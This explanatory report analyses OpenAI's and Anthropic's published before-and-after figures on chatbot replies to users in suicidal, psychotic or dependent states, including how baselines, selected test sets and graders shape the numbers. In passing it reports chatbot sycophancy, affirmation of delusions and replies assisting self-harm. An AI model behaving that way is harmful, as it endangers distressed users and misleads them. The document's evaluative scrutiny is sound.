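# What developers' before-and-after figures show about chatbot failures in user crises

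## The published figures and which models they compare

On 27 October 2025 OpenAI announced that it had changed the default model of its chatbot, ChatGPT, to respond better to people in mental distress. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners had helped with the work. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the announcement, centrally claimed that the model now fell short of the company's standards 65% to 80% less often. The claim concerns crisis failures, meaning chatbot responses to users in suicidal, psychotic or similar distress that fall short of what the evaluator defines as safe or appropriate. Here the evaluator was OpenAI, and its standard was a set of "taxonomies", written guides to desired and undesired responses in each kind of sensitive conversation.

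On the same day, OpenAI released a more technical document, *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). Developers usually publish a system card, which reports a model's safety tests, when they release the model. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development* quotes OpenAI as saying that system cards "describe safety metrics at launch". GPT-5 already had a card from its launch in August, so OpenAI issued the October results as a supplement.

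### Why the figures appeared

OpenAI had long tested its models on suicide and self-harm, but in 2025 it came under pressure to show the public how they behaved. In late April it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the predecessor of GPT-5 in ChatGPT, because the updated model was too agreeable. On 26 August the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had killed himself that spring, sued the company, alleging that ChatGPT had become his suicide coach. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), it was the first suit of its kind against OpenAI, though another family had brought a similar one against the chatbot company Character.AI the previous autumn. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reported that OpenAI later denied in court that ChatGPT had caused the death and said the chatbot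 had directed the teenager to seek help more than 100 times.

OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) on the day of the suit. The company said it had planned to wait for its next major update, but "recent heartbreaking cases" had persuaded it to share more at once. It conceded that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. It also gave an early before-and-after figure, reporting that GPT-5 had reduced non-ideal responses in mental health emergencies by more than 25% compared with GPT-4o. A week later, when OpenAI promised new protections for teenagers and people in distress, Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) noted that stories of ChatGPT encouraging suicide, or failing to step in, had been accumulating.

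On 14 October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company had "mitigated" the mental health problems and would soon allow erotica for verified adults. *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’* (Nolan, 2025) set that decision against the growing scrutiny of "AI psychosis" cases. Steven Adler, who had led product safety at OpenAI, asked for proof in a New York Times essay, reprinted in DT Next as *Moral hazard*. He called OpenAI's new statistics a small step but criticized the company for omitting the historical comparisons that would show whether matters had improved. OpenAI gave no earlier values for its estimates of how many users are in distress, though it did compare each figure on how the model responds with that of a single earlier model.

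### The three areas

OpenAI sorted the conversations into three areas. One, psychosis and mania, covers users who are losing touch with reality or are in a state of extreme energy and confidence. It also includes milder signals, such as an isolated delusion. In August, OpenAI had given the example of someone who has not slept for two nights, feels invincible and tells the chatbot that they can drive around the clock. The company admitted that ChatGPT might treat this as play and reinforce it by showing curiosity. Depression has no area of its own because OpenAI considered that its work on suicide already dealt with the most acute form.

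The area tested the longest is self-harm and suicide, which covers both open statements of intent and indirect signs. The remaining area, emotional reliance, concerns users who may be attached to the chatbot at the expense of their real relationships, well-being or obligations. With the October announcement, OpenAI added emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to the standard tests for its future models.

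### Which version stands on each side

A baseline model is the earlier model or version against which a before-and-after figure measures change. The October figures use two different baselines. OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, replacing GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default. On 15 August it made the default personality "warmer and more familiar", according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, because users had found the launch version too reserved. On 3 October it released the update meant for people in distress. In the addendum, OpenAI labels the 15 August and 3 October versions gpt-5-aug-15 and gpt-5-oct-3.

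The best-known October figures are compliance rates, the share of responses that meet the developer's own written definition of desired behaviour. For self-harm and suicide, the rate rose from 77% for the 15 August version of GPT-5 to 91% for the October update, which began to replace it seven weeks later. Many readers have mistaken this for the improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5. According to a footnote in the announcement, the same August version is the baseline for the changes in live traffic (real users' conversations with the deployed product). The only comparison of GPT-5 with GPT-4o comes from clinicians who rated responses from different models. None of the published October comparisons includes the GPT-5 launch version of 7 August.

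The two comparisons are easy to confuse because OpenAI used the phrase "the new GPT‑5 model" in both and put them in neighbouring bullet points, one with GPT-4o as the older model and the other with "the previous GPT‑5 model". The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* lists the rises in compliance without a baseline just before it mentions GPT-4o, so a reader will naturally assume that GPT-4o is the baseline for everything. DIGIT, a technology news site, made the opposite mistake and described the clinicians' result for suicide as a comparison with "the previous model". The German outlet heise online noticed in its article *ChatGPT* that the baseline changed partway through and found the reason unclear. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*, a column published that week, correctly gives ChatGPT's output in August as the baseline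 for the 65% to 80% reduction.

The table lists all nine figures from the announcement of 27 October 2025. The newer model in every column is the 3 October version of GPT-5.

| Area | Automated score: share of responses that comply (baseline: GPT-5 of 15 August) | Live traffic: estimated fall in non-compliant responses (baseline: GPT-5 of 15 August) | Clinicians' ratings: fall in undesired responses (baseline: GPT-4o) |
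|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and mania | 27% to 92% | 65% | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% to 91% | 65% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% to 97% | about 80% | 42% |

For the automated scores, a language model judged whether another model's responses were acceptable in more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations in each area. For live traffic, OpenAI estimated how often the deployed model went wrong with real users. For the clinicians' column, psychiatrists and psychologists read and rated more than 1,800 responses. OpenAI also announced that its latest models were over 95% reliable in a new set of long, difficult conversations. That figure is not in the table because the text of the announcement includes no earlier score for comparison.

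### Points and relative reductions

The automated scores are levels: each is the share of responses that passed. The numbers for live traffic and for the clinicians are relative reductions. A relative reduction is the fall in a failure rate as a share of the old rate:

relative reduction = (old failure rate − new failure rate) ÷ old failure rate

Take the self-harm score. A rise from 77% to 91% is a gain of 14 percentage points. Seen from the side of the failures, 23 responses in 100 fell short before the update and 9 in 100 after it. The fall is 14 out of 23, a relative reduction of 61%. For psychosis and mania the score rose from 27% to 92%, so failures went from 73% to 8%, and 65 out of 73 is a reduction of 89%. For emotional reliance failures fell from 50% to 3%, a reduction of 94%. (The psychosis score happens to have risen by 65 points, in the same row as a 65% fall in live traffic.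 The two 65s are unrelated.)

The same gain in points can mean very different relative reductions in failures. A 14-point rise from 20% to 34% would remove less than a fifth of the failures, while a rise from 85% to 99% would remove almost all of them. A developer can therefore report a large relative reduction after a small rise from a high score, or a large rise from a low score even though most of the failures remain. Both measures are correct, and readers can calculate either one from the before and after scores.

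A relative reduction alone does not show how many responses still fail, so heise online was wrong to infer from the 65% to 80% reduction that more than 20% did. An 80% reduction leaves a fifth of the old failures, whatever share of all responses those were. If 10 responses in 100 used to fail, 2 still do; if 50 used to fail, 10 still do. OpenAI's announcement gives no starting rate for live traffic or for the clinicians' ratings. The heise online report also misstated the clinicians' 52% figure as the share of cases in which GPT-5 responds better than GPT-4o. The clinicians found that undesired responses were 52% less common.

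Relative reductions with different baselines cannot be chained together either. Suppose GPT-4o gave 100 bad responses to a set of conversations about psychosis. If the clinicians' 39% reduction applied, the October version would give 61. If the live-traffic figure also applied, those 61 would be 35% of the August version's total, which would be about 174. GPT-5 in August would then have been far worse than GPT-4o, although OpenAI wrote that same month that it was more than 25% better. The calculation is wrong because it combines two different measures. The clinicians rated a selection of hard conversations, while the traffic estimate concerns what real users typed.

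### Anthropic's figures

On 18 December 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a similar post about suicide and self-harm and about sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear instead of what is true or good for them. The post mainly compares the Claude 4.5 models with the earlier Claude Opus 4.1, on tests ranging from single messages to real conversations that the new model takes over partway through.

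### What a downward trend would require

Each of these comparisons is between an older model and a newer one. A better result for one version than another is not enough to establish that crisis failures are becoming rarer.

A more reliable comparison would cover several successive versions, because a comparison of only two depends heavily on the baseline, which can be unusually bad. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company updated GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and reverted the update on 29 April because the model's responses were overly agreeable. Anyone who tested the model on 28 April and again on 30 April could have reported a marked improvement in sycophancy, even though OpenAI had only restored the old model. A longer series would have shown a dip and a recovery. Models are also replaced quickly. OpenAI retired both GPT-4o and GPT-5 from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, so neither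 model in the October comparisons still answers ChatGPT's users. In autumn 2026, OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page listed system cards and updates for several models of the GPT-6 family.

Comparing versions also requires the same conversations, the same grader and the same written definition of an acceptable response, since a change in any of them can move the score even if the model hasn't changed. OpenAI warned in October that its tools evolve and that later measurements "may not be directly comparable to past ones". By 14 May 2026 it was publishing a new kind of figure. Its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reported that safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases had improved by 50% in long single conversations, and by 39% across separate conversations on GPT-5.5 Instant, by then the default model. These tests cover risk that becomes clear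 only gradually, and the percentages are gains in safe responses, whereas the October announcement gave falls in unsafe ones. A 50% gain could mean a rise from 40% to 60%, which removes only a third of the failures. Readers therefore can't compare the two sets of figures directly. Adler had asked for regular reports, perhaps quarterly, of the kind that YouTube, Meta and Reddit already publish on other safety matters, and Platformer hoped for updated data within six months or a year.

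Finally, there has to be evidence, over more than one update, that the versions which do better in tests also fail less often with real users. OpenAI picks its test conversations because they are likely to produce bad responses, and it states that the error rates do not represent average traffic. A model might improve on these tests and change little in the conversations that people in distress actually have, or the reverse. Even evidence of improvement with real users would show a change in the rate of failures, not in their number. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which Platformer calculated to be 1.2 million people a week, based on an audience of 800 million. If the number of such people doubled while the failure rate in their conversations halved, and each of them talked to the chatbot as much as before, the number of crisis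 failures would stay the same.

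## Automated scores on test sets built from earlier failures

The largest improvements OpenAI reported in October 2025 were in scores on its Production Benchmarks, fixed test sets of difficult conversations built around cases that its existing models handled badly. The company introduced such sets earlier that year with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks for its user. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), recent models passed the older tests almost perfectly, so those tests were no longer useful for detecting small changes in safety. In the system card for ChatGPT agent, OpenAI told readers to expect lower scores on the harder sets.

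### How a score is made

OpenAI begins by collecting conversations in which a bad reply is likely. They resemble real traffic and cover several languages. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) describes them as close to a "worst case", typically very long and with bad replies from past models left in the earlier turns.

Each conversation stops at a message from the user, and the tested model writes the next reply. Another language model, the grader, checks that reply against the relevant OpenAI policy. Only this final reply counts, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). OpenAI's metric, not_unsafe, is the share of replies in which the grader finds no disallowed output. A score of 0.926 means that the grader found disallowed output in 74 of every 1,000 replies.

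Suppose a user has spent forty messages describing aircraft that follow them, and an older model has agreed that the pilots are watching. Every tested model receives this same conversation and writes one reply, so the test measures how well the model recovers from an older model's mistakes. The score doesn't reflect whether a new model would have questioned the story at the second message, or whether it would go wrong twenty messages after its reply. Anthropic's prefilling test, in which a new Claude model takes over a real conversation from an older one, has a similar design.

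OpenAI also runs these tests without the safeguards that surround the model in ChatGPT, according to its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026). By October 2025, the company was already redirecting sensitive conversations from some models to safer ones, and a single model's score cannot measure the effect of that redirection.

### The October results

In its addendum of 27 October, OpenAI published not_unsafe scores for 13 categories of disallowed content. Four of these categories concern users who are in distress or unhealthily attached to the chatbot. The last column shows the relative reductions calculated from the scores.

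| Category | GPT-5 of 15 August | GPT-5 of 3 October | Relative reduction in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health (delusions, psychosis, mania) | 0.273 | 0.926 | 90% |
| Emotional reliance | 0.507 | 0.976 | 95% |
| Self-harm/intent | 0.874 | 0.933 | 47% |
| Self-harm/instructions | 0.805 | 0.890 | 44% |

OpenAI created the mental health and emotional reliance sets for the October release and later ran the August version on them. The self-harm sets already existed when the August version launched. Scores rose by 65 and 47 percentage points on the two new sets, and by 6 and 8.5 points on the self-harm sets. In the other nine categories, which cover subjects such as hate and illicit advice, the changes ranged from a 0.8-point fall for extremism to a 12.5-point rise for exploitative sexual content. The addendum has no scores for GPT-4o, which OpenAI had compared with GPT-5 on the older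 sets at launch.

For mental health and emotional reliance, the percentages in the announcement of the same day are these scores with the decimals cut off. OpenAI therefore seems to have called the same measure compliance with its taxonomies in one document and not_unsafe in the other.

The self-harm figures don't fit this pattern. OpenAI announced a rise from 77% to 91%, but in the addendum the August version scored 87.4% on one self-harm category and 80.5% on the other. Both scores are above 77%, so no weighted average of them could produce the announced figure. OpenAI must have used other conversations or a different measure for the announcement, and it doesn't explain the difference. The difference matters because failures fell by 61% on the announced figures but by less than half in both of the addendum's categories.

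### Choosing conversations that a model failed

A test set made from one model's failures puts that model at a disadvantage. Imagine 1,000 prompts and two models, an old one and a new one. Each fails 100 of the prompts, and 20 of those failures are the same. The models are equally safe overall, but their scores depend on which prompts go into the test:

| Test set | Old model's score | New model's score |
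|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 prompts | 90% | 90% |
| The 100 prompts that the old model failed | 0% | 80% |
| The 100 prompts that the new model failed | 80% | 0% |
| The 180 prompts that at least one of them failed | 44% | 44% |

A developer that built the test from the old model's failures could report a rise from 0% to 80% although nothing had improved. If the test were built from the new model's failures instead, the same two models would show a steep drop. The test set in the last row is fair to both models because it keeps every prompt that either one failed and drops only those that both passed. OpenAI used this method in December 2025 for a test of jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training), removing the examples on which all its models, including GPT-4o, were consistently safe.

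In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) measured the effect in tests of language understanding. They took four existing tests and removed the questions that a given model could answer easily. They repeated this with 18 different models as the filter, then compared all the models on the remaining questions. On one test, most models originally scored between 80% and 90%, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. The ranking of the models changed with the choice of filter, and a model did particularly badly when it came from the same pretrained base as the filter.

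Filtering also left a disproportionate number of questions on which human annotators disagreed about the right answer. The same could happen with crisis conversations, since one clinician may consider a reply too blunt while another considers it suitably clear. The comparison of two models would then depend largely on debatable cases. Phang and colleagues studied multiple-choice and classification tasks, though, so the effects may differ in size for crisis conversations. They did not conclude that developers should abandon hard test sets.

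The effect of selection on the October scores depends on which models' failures went into the test sets. OpenAI refers only to "existing models" and has not disclosed which ones it used or how many conversations each contributed. If it mainly used the August version of GPT-5, that version's scores of 27% and 51% are partly a result of the selection. If it used older models such as GPT-4o, the selection gives neither version of GPT-5 an obvious advantage. OpenAI has been more specific about other tests. Its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, describes a test for gender stereotypes made up of more than 600 prompts that often drew biased replies from GPT-4o-mini.

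In *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum*, a blog post named after OpenAI's document, the software developer Simon Willison complained that there was "vanishingly little detail" about what the Production Benchmarks test beyond category names such as "mental health". OpenAI has published a one-sentence description of each of the two new categories. Outsiders can't examine the test conversations or run another company's model on them.

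Even so, selection alone is unlikely to explain gains this large. In the example, the new model reaches 80% because it shares only a fifth of the old model's failures. But the October version is an update of the August one, and closely related models tend to fail on the same cases, as Phang and colleagues found for models with a common base. If OpenAI had changed nothing relevant, the October version would probably have failed most of the mental health set too.

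This bias is less likely to affect the self-harm scores. Those test sets already existed when the August version launched, so OpenAI could not have filled them with conversations that version had failed on, unless it revised the sets afterwards. Failures on them still fell by 47% and 44%. These gains are stronger evidence of improvement than the larger ones in the new categories.

### The size of the sets

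Scores also vary by chance, especially on small test sets. OpenAI's announcement mentions more than 1,000 conversations in each area, but the addendum gives no set sizes, margins of error or significance tests. The 65-point rise for mental health would be far beyond chance even with only 100 conversations. The 5.9-point rise for self-harm/intent is harder to judge without the set size. It would be more than four times the standard error (the typical size of chance variation) with 1,000 conversations, but only about 1.4 times with 100, which could easily be luck.

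By May 2026 OpenAI had begun to publish a significance test, the exact McNemar test, with these scores. The test uses only the conversations that one model passes and the other fails, and gives the probability that coin tosses would split them at least as unevenly. In the card for GPT-5.5 Instant, a fall from 0.904 to 0.827 in the hate category was not statistically significant, although it was larger than the rise in self-harm/intent seven months earlier.

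The extremism results in that card also give a rough estimate of how small a test set can be. GPT-5.3 Instant passed every conversation and GPT-5.5 Instant passed 94.3%, yet OpenAI reported no significant change. At the customary 5% threshold, and if the grader scored each conversation once, a drop of that size would be non-significant only if GPT-5.5 Instant failed five conversations or fewer, which would mean the set contained fewer than 90. The self-harm sets may be larger, but this estimate suggests that not every Production Benchmark has 1,000 conversations.

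### One definition for training and grading

OpenAI uses its taxonomies to teach the model how to respond and to track how well it does. A higher score therefore shows that the model's replies more closely fit the company's definition of a good reply. Whether those replies are better for the user depends on whether that definition is right.

The announcement includes a sample reply to a user who believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The model tells the user that no aircraft or outside force can do this, suggests breathing and grounding exercises, and recommends a crisis line. Such a direct denial might calm some users but make others stop listening. If the taxonomy counted the denial as desirable, training would make it more common and the grader would score it favorably each time, so the score would rise whichever effect it had on users.

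External mental health experts reviewed OpenAI's definitions, and clinicians wrote ideal responses for the project. Some overlap between the training and grading standards is hard to avoid, because a developer that trained a model to one standard and graded it by another would mostly be measuring the difference between the two. But any mistake in the definitions will affect both the model and the grader, so more test conversations will not reveal it. Clinicians who rate the replies by their own judgement provide a partial check.

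The overlap would be more serious if OpenAI had trained the model on the test conversations or on very similar ones. The company has addressed this for other tests. In the GPT-5.2 card, it said that its two tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, came from the same data as its training examples. It warned that the results did not show how the model would handle new attacks. On one of these tests, the score rose from 0.575 for GPT-5.1 Instant to 0.997 for GPT-5.2 Instant. For a test of cybersecurity advice, OpenAI said the test data did not overlap with the training data.

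OpenAI has made neither statement about the mental health and emotional reliance sets. The prompt injection result shows that training on closely related material can raise a score by more than 40 points. It doesn't prove that this happened in October, but it makes the missing information important. If OpenAI kept the crisis conversations out of training, saying so would make the 65-point gain much more convincing.

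### Errors by the automated grader

OpenAI has acknowledged several mistakes by its automated graders. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 0.941 on a self-harm test that combines text and images. OpenAI reviewed the failures by hand, found that the grader had wrongly flagged some replies, and concluded that the model met the company's launch requirements. On the filtered jailbreak test, GPT-5.2 Instant scored 0.878, down from 0.976 for its predecessor. OpenAI attributed part of the drop to grader errors and the rest to a real regression in one category.

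GPT-5.5 had a similar problem in April 2026. Its score for hate was 0.868, down from 0.943 for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI traced the lower score to users' requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow.

All these errors made a model look less safe than it was, and OpenAI found them by investigating disappointing results. If a grader instead passes a harmful reply, the score rises and gives nobody a reason to investigate. OpenAI does not report similarly inspecting the replies that passed the October tests. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI disclosed that human reviewers agreed with the automated grader 75% of the time on a test for factual errors. Neither October document has a comparable figure for the grader of crisis conversations.

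A grader that makes errors at the same rates for both models will usually understate an improvement. Suppose it misses 10% of bad replies and wrongly flags 5% of good ones. If the true failure rate falls from 70% to 5%, the measured rate falls from 64.5% to 9.25%. The true relative reduction is 93%, but the measured reduction is 86%.

Grading mistakes can also favour one model. If a grader tends to pass any reply that includes a crisis line and a sympathetic opening, a model trained to write such replies will score well even when the rest of its answer is harmful. This risk is greatest when training and grading follow the same written guide.

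Graders also change over time. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI had to recompute GPT-5's scores to compare them with those of later models, because OpenAI had changed its graders since the launch. The two October columns come from the same document, so they are easier to compare with each other than with the values OpenAI published when it re-scored the same versions that November.

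### The claim about long conversations

The announcement's figure of over 95% reliability comes from a new set of long conversations. OpenAI based them on real-world scenarios and chose them because the model was likely to fail. The figure relates to the weakness in long conversations that the company admitted in August. A chart caption describes the October version as safer than before and better at staying safe as conversations lengthen.

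OpenAI does not define reliability, so the figure could mean very different things. If 95% of whole conversations were free of bad replies, 5 in 100 contained at least one. If 95% of individual replies were acceptable and failures occurred at random, a conversation with 40 replies would have a 13% chance of containing no failures. OpenAI also does not report the number of conversations, their length or the exact models behind the estimate.

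The test also covers only conversations in which, according to the chart's caption, users ask for instructions for self-harm or suicide. A model can consistently refuse such requests and still miss a user's growing despair, or encourage a delusion over several weeks. The result therefore addresses only part of the weakness that OpenAI had admitted.

### Hard cases and ordinary use

OpenAI has a good reason to test on hard cases, because crisis failures are so rare in ordinary traffic that a random sample reveals little about them. Williams and colleagues estimated that GPT-5 Thinking, the version that reasons at length before it answers, gave unsafe assistance with self-harm in 5.6 of every 100,000 replies. A random sample of 1,000 replies would most likely contain no such failure, and collecting 100 failures would take about 1.8 million replies. A set of 1,000 hard conversations produces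 enough failures to compare two models, with far less effort. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT 5.5*, welcomed this approach because it leaves room for models to improve on OpenAI's tests.

OpenAI acknowledges that error rates on hard cases do not represent average traffic. A developer could still hope that a new model that fails less on the hard set should also fail less with real users.

Williams and colleagues tested this with four successive Thinking models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. For nine categories of disallowed content, they compared each change in the hard-test scores with the change in the failure rate that they later estimated from live traffic. The hard-test scores predicted the direction correctly in 16 of 27 cases. Where the live rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, they were right in 7 of 13, which is close to chance. These counts slightly understate the tests' accuracy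 because they include three extremism cases in which no model failed the test, so the scores could not indicate a direction. Without those cases, the scores were right in 16 of 24 cases, including 7 of the 10 with large changes.

For self-harm, failure rates on the hard test changed in the same direction as those in live traffic for two of the three new models, but the test overstated the improvement. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, the share of failures on the test fell from 5.1% to 1.3%, a relative drop of 75%, while the estimated rate in live traffic fell from 5.6 to 3.7 per 100,000 replies, a 34% drop. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, test failures rose by about 40% while the live rate barely changed.

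The comparison covers the Thinking models, whereas the October figures are for ChatGPT's faster default model, and the nine categories do not include mental health or emotional reliance. The live rates for self-harm are also based on very few failures. At a rate of 5 per 100,000, the sample of about 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations would have contained about ten, so chance could account for much of the gap between the two measures.

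## The same models re-scored in later OpenAI system cards

In most of its system cards, OpenAI re-scores several older models alongside the new one. The new scores show whether a reported gain appears again when the model is retested. They also extend the comparison beyond two versions of GPT-5.

### The October gains in November

OpenAI released GPT-5.1 on 12 November 2025, sixteen days after publishing the October results. For the GPT-5.1 system card, it ran both versions of GPT-5 through the Production Benchmarks again.

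| Category | August version, scored in October | August version, scored in November | October version, scored in October | October version, scored in November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm/intent | 0.874 | 0.893 | 0.933 | 0.893 |
| Self-harm/instructions | 0.805 | 0.858 | 0.890 | 0.943 |
| Mental health | 0.273 | 0.251 | 0.926 | 0.944 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.507 | 0.688 | 0.976 | 0.986 |

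The two versions now had the same score on self-harm/intent. The August version's score had risen by 1.9 points and the October version's had fallen by 4, erasing the improvement OpenAI had just reported. The gain on self-harm/instructions was still 8.5 points, because both versions scored 5.3 points higher than before. The gains in the two newer categories were also still large, although the August version's score for emotional reliance rose by 18 points. OpenAI labels both versions by date, so the models themselves had presumably not changed.

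Chance is unlikely to explain why the gain disappeared. In the November results for self-harm/intent, two other models scored 0.959 and 0.958. If OpenAI scored each model once on the same conversations, the set must have had at least 500 for the scores to differ by so little. On a set of that size, the October gain of 5.9 points would be about three times its standard error, large enough for most researchers to accept it as real. The gain probably disappeared because OpenAI had changed the conversations or the grader in between, which a margin of error doesn't account for.

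GPT-5.1 Instant, the new default model, did worse than the October version it replaced in the two areas where OpenAI had just claimed the most progress. It scored 0.883 for mental health, down from 0.944, and 0.945 for emotional reliance, down from 0.986. OpenAI called both regressions slight, but in October it had described its progress as relative reductions in failures. In the same terms, failures doubled for mental health and almost quadrupled for emotional reliance. GPT-5.1 Instant still scored far higher than the August version.

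The November card also has the first mental health scores for the Thinking models. GPT-5 Thinking scored 0.466, so it failed more than half of the set when the October update had already raised the default model's score above 0.9. GPT-5.1 Thinking reached 0.684, but its emotional reliance score was 0.785, down from GPT-5 Thinking's 0.812. A month later, GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 0.915 on mental health and 0.955 on emotional reliance.

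### Self-harm scores from card to card

Self-harm is the only crisis area for which OpenAI kept publishing scores on fixed conversations after December 2025. The table gives the default models' scores from four system cards. The March scores come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026), and the August scores come from its *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for an update that replaced the Instant models in ChatGPT with new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna.

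| Model | December 2025 | March 2026 | May 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 0.925 | 0.874 | 0.836 | – |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.938 | 0.923 | 0.936 | – |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | – | 0.895 | 0.884 | 0.846 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant (launch) | – | – | 0.878 | 0.844 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant (May update) | – | – | – | 0.875 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant (June update) | – | – | – | 0.937 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | – | – | – | 0.934 |
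| GPT-5.6 Luna (August) | – | – | – | 0.932 |

GPT-5.1 Instant's score fell 8.9 points in five months, from 0.925 in the December card to 0.836 in the May card. Within a single card, successive default models differed by more than that only once, when GPT-5.2 scored 10 points higher than GPT-5.1 in May. Comparing scores from different cards can therefore give the wrong answer. In the May card, GPT-5.5 scored 0.878, which is 4.2 points higher than GPT-5.1, but it would look worse than GPT-5.1 if compared with the older model's December score.

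The size of an improvement also depends on which system card the scores come from. From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, failures fell by 17% in the December scores, 39% in the March scores and 61% in the May scores. All three figures compare the same two models by name, in the same category and on the same metric, so a company could truthfully publish any of them.

The order of the models is more stable. GPT-5.2 beat GPT-5.1 in all three cards that include both, and GPT-5.3 did worse than GPT-5.2 in both cards that include that pair. GPT-5.3 and the launch version of GPT-5.5 were nearly level in May and again in August. For this test, then, the direction of a change between models is better evidence than its size.

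OpenAI gives general reasons why scores change. It tests the latest versions of older models, which it may have updated since launch, and results vary somewhat from run to run. Since July 2026, OpenAI has also said in its system cards that policies, graders and datasets change over time, so readers should generally not compare scores across cards.

GPT-5.1's score dropped between December and May, while GPT-5.2's barely moved. A stricter grader alone should have lowered both. An update to GPT-5.1 would explain the difference, and so would new test conversations of a kind that GPT-5.1 handles badly.

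Something seems to have changed in the self-harm tests in particular between May and August. Both models that appear in both cards scored 3 to 4 points lower on the fixed conversations. On a separate test that combines text and images, GPT-5.3 Instant fell from 0.993 to 0.871 on self-harm and GPT-5.5 Instant from 0.982 to 0.868. Neither model's score changed by more than 2 points in the other three image categories. GPT-5.3's failure rate on self-harm images rose from 0.7% to 12.9%, about eighteen times the earlier figure, although OpenAI says values "may vary slightly" from those published at launch.

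This matters for the most encouraging result in the table, the rise from 0.844 for the launch version of GPT-5.5 Instant to 0.937 for its June update. If OpenAI had added conversations to the test that GPT-5.3 and the first GPT-5.5 had failed, those two models' scores would have dropped, as they did, and later models would have had an advantage because the added conversations were other models' failures, not their own. OpenAI doesn't say in the cards whether it did this.

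### Renamed and merged categories

OpenAI also changed the labels in its tables, reporting self-harm/intent and self-harm/instructions separately in October and November 2025 but publishing a single self-harm score in December. The single score doesn't show whether a model is missing signs that someone is suicidal or giving out dangerous instructions. In the November figures, the October update made no difference to self-harm/intent but clearly improved self-harm/instructions. A combined score would have shown a modest improvement overall.

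In December, OpenAI reported a merged score for two categories it had previously scored separately. GPT-5.1 Instant had scored 0.909 and 0.950 on the separate categories, and its merged score of 0.925 lies between them. GPT-5.1 Thinking had scored 0.958 and 0.950, but its merged score was 0.937, lower than both. No weighted average of the earlier scores can produce that result, so OpenAI must have changed something else or measured the model again.

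OpenAI stopped publishing fixed-conversation scores for mental health and emotional reliance after December 2025, when GPT-5.2 Instant scored 0.995 and 0.938. These two areas, which had shown the largest gains in October 2025, therefore have scores on the original kind of test in only three cards. By May 2026 OpenAI had also merged harassment into hate and renamed its violence category "gore".

### Old scores in new tables

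The Thinking models have a separate series of scores, published in the December, April and July cards. The July scores come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which introduced the first versions of Sol and Luna along with a third model, Terra.

| Model | December 2025 | April 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 0.937 | 0.926 | 0.926 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.963 | 0.961 | 0.961 |
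| GPT-5.4 Thinking | – | 0.987 | 0.987 |
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | – | 0.959 | 0.917 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | – | – | 0.945 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (July) | – | – | 0.962 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (July) | – | – | 0.954 |

GPT-5.4 had the lowest failure rate in this series, at 1.3%, a third of GPT-5.2's. According to the website AI Productivity, OpenAI described this improvement as statistically significant in GPT-5.4's system card. GPT-5.5 failed three times as often as GPT-5.4. OpenAI said in April that the regressions were not significant "for most categories", but did not say whether self-harm was an exception.

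The three oldest models' July scores match their April scores to the third decimal in every category, including hate, even though OpenAI had merged harassment into that category since April. OpenAI seems to have copied the old values into the new table and measured only GPT-5.5 and the GPT-5.6 models again, so the matching scores are not evidence that the older models' results were stable.

Sol's 0.945 in the July table and GPT-5.4's 0.987 probably come from different versions of the test, so Sol may not fail four times as often as the scores suggest. GPT-5.5's score fell 4.2 points between the two cards, and GPT-5.4's might have fallen by a similar amount if OpenAI had tested it again. Sol's 2.8-point lead over GPT-5.5 is a better comparison because OpenAI apparently tested both for the same card.

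### Conversations with a simulated user

All the scores so far are based on one reply at the end of a fixed conversation. Before launching GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026, OpenAI introduced dynamic evaluations for mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. In these, a simulated user reacts to the model's replies, so each conversation develops differently. OpenAI describes the simulated users as realistic but adversarial. It built these tests, like the fixed sets, around cases that its existing models handled badly.

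In the earlier example of the user who believes that aircraft are following them, the tested model's replies would now affect what the simulated user says next. If the model gently questions the belief, the user may become calmer, which makes the following messages easier to answer, but if it agrees, the user may go further and the model then has to respond to that. This is closer to real use and can reveal problems that develop only over a long exchange.

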